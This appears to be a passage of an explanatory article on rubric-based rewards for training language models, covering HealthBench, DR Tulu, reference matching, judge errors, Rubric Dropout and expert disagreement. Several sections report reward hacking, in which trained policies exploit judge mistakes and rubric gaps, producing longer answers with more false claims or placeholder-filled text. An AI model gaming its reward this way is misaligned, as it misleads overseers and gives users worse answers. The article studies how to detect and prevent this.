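Answer A also recommends ibuprofen, which can cause serious bleeding in people who take warfarin, while answer B warns against it. No criterion mentions other medicines, so A still scores 0.67 and training makes answers like it more probable. If whoever wrote the criteria had thought to add a fourth, with a weight of 3, for avoiding drugs that interact with warfarin, A would score 4/9 (0.44) and B 6/9 (0.67).

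### HealthBench and the gains from rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues tested their medical models on OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for which physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria. The criteria cover qualities such as accuracy, completeness and communication. Some describe harmful responses and carry negative weights, so a bad answer can score below zero.

A language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, so the score depends on how well that model agrees with doctors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with human graders in medicine and science. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, which weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally. A grader that marked everything as met could score at most 50. HealthBench and a similar benchmark had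 reported agreement between human graders in the same range as the models' results.

In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues used part of HealthBench for training and tested on another 1,000 conversations. All but the first of these models learned by GRPO from a judge's scores:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
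| The same, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' own rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer and a rubric each added about eight points to the judge's plain score, and using both added 12. Rubrics that a language model wrote from a reference answer did as well as the physicians' own. A fixed list of general criteria for every prompt did worse than criteria specific to each question.

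The baseline is an LLM judge's overall score, not a reward model trained on people's preferences. HealthBench also favours rubrics because it grades answers with them, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that avoids these two problems, training with rubrics beat training with the judge's overall score by at most 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

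### Criteria that change during training

A research report may contain facts that the writer of the rubric didn't know. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) therefore let the criteria change while training an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write reports with citations. Before training, a language model ran a search on each question and used the results to write initial criteria, which stayed in use throughout training.

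At each step, the policy wrote several reports on the same question. The rubric writer read them with their search results and proposed new criteria. Positive criteria covered strengths or useful facts that the rubric had missed, while negative ones covered faults, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate. The method resembles Dynalize's penalties, but the new criteria can also reward good work.

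To keep the list short, the method removes any new criterion on which all the reports score the same, since such a criterion can't affect a comparison within the group. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps the top ones. This favours common differences over rare ones. Among 16 reports, a fault found in eight gives a standard deviation of 0.5, while a fault found in one gives 0.24, even if it is more dangerous.

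Changing the criteria during training raised the average score by at most two points, and the gain grew as training went on. Basing the initial rubrics on a search also helped. In a shorter test with fixed criteria, search-based rubrics raised the average from 54.7 to 56.7, compared with 55.6 for rubrics written from the model's own knowledge and 54.8 for general instructions.

The finished model, DR Tulu, averaged 65.6 on four tests of long answers, close to OpenAI Deep Research's 64.9. It did less well on 47 expert-written questions about genetic diseases, where a report had to reach a particular answer. Systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini recovered more of the required facts, though DR Tulu was competitive in supporting its claims with evidence. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher reward during training didn't always mean better test results.

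### Learning criteria from expert writing

Rubrics that list what a text should contain can be especially misleading when used to judge writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, language models wrote missing sections of published computer science papers, and other models compared them with the originals. These judges preferred the machine-written section 63.5% to 84.6% of the time without a rubric, and scored it higher every time when given an ordinary machine-written rubric.

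Those rubrics listed the paper's claims, methods and results, so they rewarded introductions and abstracts that covered the whole paper, though the human writers had deliberately left much of this out. To correct the rubrics, the researchers repeatedly revised the instructions for writing them. After each attempt, a language model was shown where the rubrics failed and how far they favoured the human sections, then proposed new instructions. The final rubrics rewarded sections that were selective and concise. On five papers held out from this process, the machine sections scored 4.2 points above the human ones under the original rubrics and about 2.8 points below them under the final ones.

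The policy could still overfit to the written criteria. Training against the first set of criteria raised its score on that set from 8.1 to 11.0, on a scale where the human text scores 10, but lowered its score on a second set from 10.4 to 7.0. Another round of training against both sets fixed this. The final model scored 9.6 on a third set that the researchers had not used in training, level with Claude Opus 5.5.

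In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model's sections to the original model's by 16 to 2. The sections came from their own papers, so they knew the subject well, but they were also testing their own method. Results on Wikipedia articles were much weaker. Training raised the model's score from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The researchers suspect that the judge used in training was too weak to apply the criteria to these articles.

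### Matching a reference answer

A program can also compare an answer with a good example, which removes the judge from training. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, had GPT-4o-mini list the key points of each reference answer and pick out the keywords for each point. For every point, the program finds the longest run of keywords that the two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and computes

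score = length of the shared sequence / length of the longer keyword list

If the reference has "rest, ice, elevation" and the answer has "ice, rest, elevation", the shared sequence has two of the three keywords, so the score is 0.67. The content reward is the average score across points. A second reward comes from short programs that check style, such as length and formatting, and the final reward is the average of the two.

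Jiang and colleagues compared this with a conventional reward model and with a rubric judge modelled on Gunjal and colleagues' method. They trained the same 7-billion-weight model with GRPO on 10,000 general requests:

| Reward | Average of five tests | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward model | 37.3 | 32.8 | 43.2 |
| Rubric judge | 37.2 | 31.6 | 43.9 |
| Reference answers | 39.8 | 33.6 | 47.8 |

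The rubric judge did no better than the preference reward model. Most of the advantage of reference answers came from IFEval and another instruction-following test, where checks on length and format should help most. The differences were small on ordinary chat.

The requests were general, so these results may not carry over to medicine. Keyword matching is weak there because "take ibuprofen" and "don't take ibuprofen" contain the same keyword. It also gives no credit for a correct point that the references lack, though using three references instead of one reduces that problem.

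### Mistaken judges and incomplete rubrics

A policy trained on a rubric can exploit mistakes in the judge's verdicts or gaps in the rubric. To distinguish between these, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then checked the judges' verdicts using the three models they had already compared with human graders.

Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three checkers. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. HealthBench scores peaked at step 200 with the weak judge and then lost a quarter of their improvement. With the stronger judge, they kept rising.

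Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. Most often, they accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement, such as one that named a drug but not its dose when the criterion asked for both. They also credited claims that an answer had only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. Narrower criteria might prevent some of these errors.

The second problem remained even with a stronger judge. When the three checkers used the rubric, they preferred the medical answers of the model trained with that judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness improved by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

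One possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, while less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing every way an answer could mislead is harder than listing the facts it should mention. During training, the answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues observed these patterns together but did not train on a more balanced rubric, so the cause is uncertain.

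HealthBench's criteria also mostly reward including things, which carries 76% of the weight. This may explain why, in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, a model's HealthBench score rose while language models judging without a rubric rated its answers as worse than before. It is also a reason to be cautious about Gunjal and colleagues' gains on HealthBench. However, no doctors compared the finished answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, and language models judging without a rubric have their own biases.

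The researchers also found a way to tell when to stop training that takes little compute. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how probable those answers were for the same policy without the rubric. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the checkers' scores. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising almost to the end, so it did not indicate when to stop.

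### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make a fixed rubric harder to exploit by ignoring a random part of it at each step. They scored all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stayed comparable.

Suppose two answers are each six points ahead of their group, one because of a single criterion worth six points and the other because it leads by one point on each of six criteria. If each criterion then has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by three points on average. But the first answer's lead is always six or zero, while the second's is between two and four about 78% of the time. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gives a less steady signal than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

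They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check progress on other benchmarks. The stronger judge's scores for an 8-billion-weight model were:

| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

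Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. Late in training without dropout, answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. Peak scores were close with and without dropout, so a developer who could afford regular checks with a strong judge could stop training at the peak and would gain little from dropout. Dropout is more useful when such checks are too expensive, since the stronger judge cost at least 20 times as much per token.

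Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because if two criteria test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results further. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. This seems to conflict with DR Tulu's practice of keeping the criteria whose scores vary most, although DR Tulu also keeps replacing them.

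### Experts who disagree under the same rubric

All these methods assume that experts would agree on whether an answer meets the criteria. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 machine-written responses about mental health on eight qualities. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want. This means that differences between the responses accounted for at most roughly 30% of the variation in ratings.

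The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong answer could do the most damage. Their ratings differed systematically, with average gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Each had a consistent view of good care, including how much risk to tolerate and how directive a model should be. Averaging their ratings would produce a standard that none of them holds, as would averaging the ratings of readers with opposed tastes in fiction.

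Agreement can be much higher with narrower questions. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental health chatbots, reports agreement of 0.77 between practising clinicians who rated the same simulated conversations, after its designers narrowed the questions and put them in a fixed sequence. The two studies used different measures and material, so their figures are only roughly comparable. A precise rubric can also produce agreement by settling a disputed question in advance. If the rubric requires a chatbot to recommend emergency care, clinicians can agree on whether the chatbot did so and still disagree on whether it should have.

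### Written criteria and overall preferences

With a rubric, people can at least see such choices and argue about them. A doctor who reads the rubric for the twisted ankle can notice that it has no criterion about other medicines and add one before training begins. Mahmoud and colleagues could classify nearly 13,000 criteria and find that most rewarded adding material. A conventional reward model has no such list, so developers have to infer its biases from its scores. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training. A readable rubric still needs a reliable judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in judges to study when policies begin to exploit them.

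An overall preference can reflect a fault that nobody thought to list in a rubric. A doctor comparing the two ankle answers would probably reject the one that recommended ibuprofen, even if the rubric didn't mention the drug. But the doctor has to notice the danger, which a confident tone can hide, and a reward model needs many comparisons to learn what the doctors objected to.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* combines the two approaches. A judge compares pairs of answers on one criterion at a time, and an answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Every 100 steps, the method adds a criterion and gives it half the total weight, so the policy never trains for long on the same target. On HealthBench, the trained model improved by 14.6% over its starting point, while a model trained with rubrics written for each question improved less. The method still depends on someone choosing good criteria.

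### Judging research proposals

Choosing good criteria is harder when experts recognise quality but struggle to define it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The benchmark uses only labels in which they reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs.

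The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the model's result is hard to tell from guessing.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while the models wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. More effort might improve the models' judgements, but it might also change the researchers' preferences, and so the labels the models have to match.
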